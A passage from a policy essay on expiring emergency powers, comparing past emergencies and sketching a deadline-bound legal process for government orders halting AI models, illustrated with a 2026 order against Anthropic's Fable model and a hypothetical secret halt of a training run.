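| Emergency | The clock | What happened | What the clock missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, after the Paris attacks of November 2015 | 12 days, then a new law for each extension | Parliament extended it six times, and it ended after almost two years | A law of October 2017 had put milder versions of the main powers into ordinary law |
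| UK, Coronavirus Act 2020 | Two years, with a Commons vote every six months | Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest lapsed in March 2022 | Ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under a public health law from 1984 |
| Canada, truckers' protests of February 2022 | 30 days, with votes in both Houses | The government ended it after nine days | The government's legal advice, which it kept from the inquiry |

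The Canadian case comes closest to what defenders of expiring powers have in mind. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau declared the emergency on 14 February, when protesters' trucks had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks. The Commons approved it a week later by 185 votes to 151, and he revoked it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating. The Emergencies Act then required him to set up an inquiry that would report within about a year. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led it, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal standard. A federal court disagreed in January 2024. Canadians could compare the two conclusions and decide for themselves, but neither judge could test the legal advice that ministers said they had relied on.

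None of these emergencies began with a secret finding, so opponents could dispute them from the first day.

### What people proposed in 2025 and 2026

Reformers of the National Emergencies Act mostly want to reverse the default, so that emergencies lapse unless Congress votes to continue them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would set the limit at 30 days. This would avoid the difficulty that *Chadha* created, because a president who wants to continue an emergency won't veto a resolution approving it. Eighteen Republican senators signed on to a version in 2019. A House committee unanimously approved another in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Representative Chip Roy had a new text, the House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), ready in June 2026.

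The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many American emergency powers "near-blank checks" in a chapter summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), they too want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by the courts.

Proposals about AI have dealt more with stopping development than with what happens afterwards. On 4 June 2026, eight days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic called for a system for governments and developers to decide together to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company compared this to the regulation of nuclear weapons. The company conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than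 missile silos, and that a developer who carried on in secret could take the lead. Earlier that year, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block models that independent testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. But he opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

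Amodei's waiting period ends automatically after a set time, without a vote. If it bound only one company, that company could lose significant ground to its rivals. If the rivals' best task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 41% in 60 days and 67% in 90. If the waiting period bound every developer, none would lose ground to a rival that obeyed it. The power to block a model raises harder questions about renewal. Common Dreams' account mentions neither an expiry date for a block nor anyone who would have to approve extending it.

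### A halt order with a clock

The following design is only an illustration. It doesn't come from any bill, and other deadlines might work as well.

In this design, a judge decides on the first renewal of a halt order and the full Congress decides on the second. A small bipartisan committee of Congress couldn't renew the order in the United States because, under *Chadha*, a committee's vote can't by itself change what a company may legally do.

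| Day | What must happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials register the order with a judge and publish a notice with its number, its legal basis and the date it lapses | The developer may ignore the order |
| 3 | Officials send their full reasons and the test results to the leaders of both parties on one committee, who may each bring an expert | The order lapses |
| 7 | A second laboratory repeats the test | The order lapses |
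| 10 | The judge hears the developer and extends the order, once, for 20 days | The order lapses |
| 30 | Congress passes a joint resolution to continue it | The order lapses |
| 180 | Officials publish their reasons, without the method of attack | The government compensates the developer |

The three-day deadline is stricter than the seven days the Federal Reserve has to report an emergency loan, but officials who have just signed an order should already have their reasons.

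The law would have to make this the only way to halt a model. Otherwise the commerce secretary could avoid the deadlines by sending another "is informed" letter, much as Trump moved his tariffs to other laws. Even that might not be enough, since Bush bypassed the 1978 surveillance statute, which was by its own terms the exclusive means of carrying out this sort of wiretap. Companies can make such evasion harder by refusing to cooperate. Qwest, a large phone company, reportedly refused to hand over its customers' records without a court order. The 2008 immunity gave companies less reason to follow Qwest's example, so an AI law should give no immunity to anyone who obeys an unregistered order.

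### The Fable order under these rules

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. Under this design, the Commerce Department would have published a notice that evening, four days before Bloomberg published the letter. By 15 June, legislators from both parties would have had the evidence, including anything the government knew about Chinese access to Mythos. The administration had given several reasons in public and to reporters, but before a judge it would have had to choose the ones it could support.

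The second test, due by 19 June, would probably have confirmed that people could bypass Fable's safeguards, since Anthropic itself had seen the technique work. But the disagreement was over whether the bypass gave anyone abilities that other public models didn't already offer. Repeating the bypass wouldn't settle that, so the law should require the second laboratory to run the same tasks on comparable models.

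The judge would have had to rule by 22 June. After a refusal, Fable would have returned about a week sooner than it did. An extension would have let the order run until 12 July, but Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, so Congress would never have voted. The published reasons would have been due on 9 December.

The deadlines would therefore have changed the length of the order by eight days at most, and would not have prevented the worldwide shutdown on the first night. They would have had a greater effect on what people knew and when they knew it.

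### A secret order to stop a training run

Suppose that on 1 March the department orders a company to stop training an unreleased model because a half-trained version already gives expert help with making pathogens. Customers see no change. In its public notice, the department says only that order number 3 applies to an unreleased frontier model and lapses on 11 March.

Even this reveals a lot, because the other frontier developers will quickly deny receiving an order. If the company's name would lead thieves to the model, the judge could let officials delay the notice, but the judge and the committee would still know about the order from the start.

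Independent testing is also harder than it was with Fable, because nobody outside the company can try this model. The second laboratory would have to work on the company's premises, since sending the weights elsewhere would create a new opportunity to steal them.

Idle chips would give the company a strong reason to settle. If it had set aside 100,000 chips for the run, at $2 per chip per hour, ten idle days would cost $48 million and thirty would cost $144 million, less the value of any other work the chips could do. On the eighth day it might promise to remove some biology papers from the training data and give officials weekly access, and the department would drop the order. Training would then continue under a private agreement with no end date, without a ruling from the judge or a vote in Congress. The Fable order ended in a somewhat similar bargain. Officials should have to register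 settlements too, and each should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless somebody with authority renews it.

Without a settlement, Congress would have to vote by 31 March. A joint resolution is a public law, so the order's existence could stay secret for 30 days at most. Members could study the evidence in a closed session, although few read the full Iraq estimate when they had a similar chance.

The two chambers might also fail to agree. The company could then resume training a model that two laboratories had found dangerous, and that would become more capable as it trained. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the judge extend the order while the chambers negotiated, but officials would then have less reason to want a vote. The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit involves a similar trade-off, but a missed deadline could do far more harm with a dangerous model than with a sanctions order.
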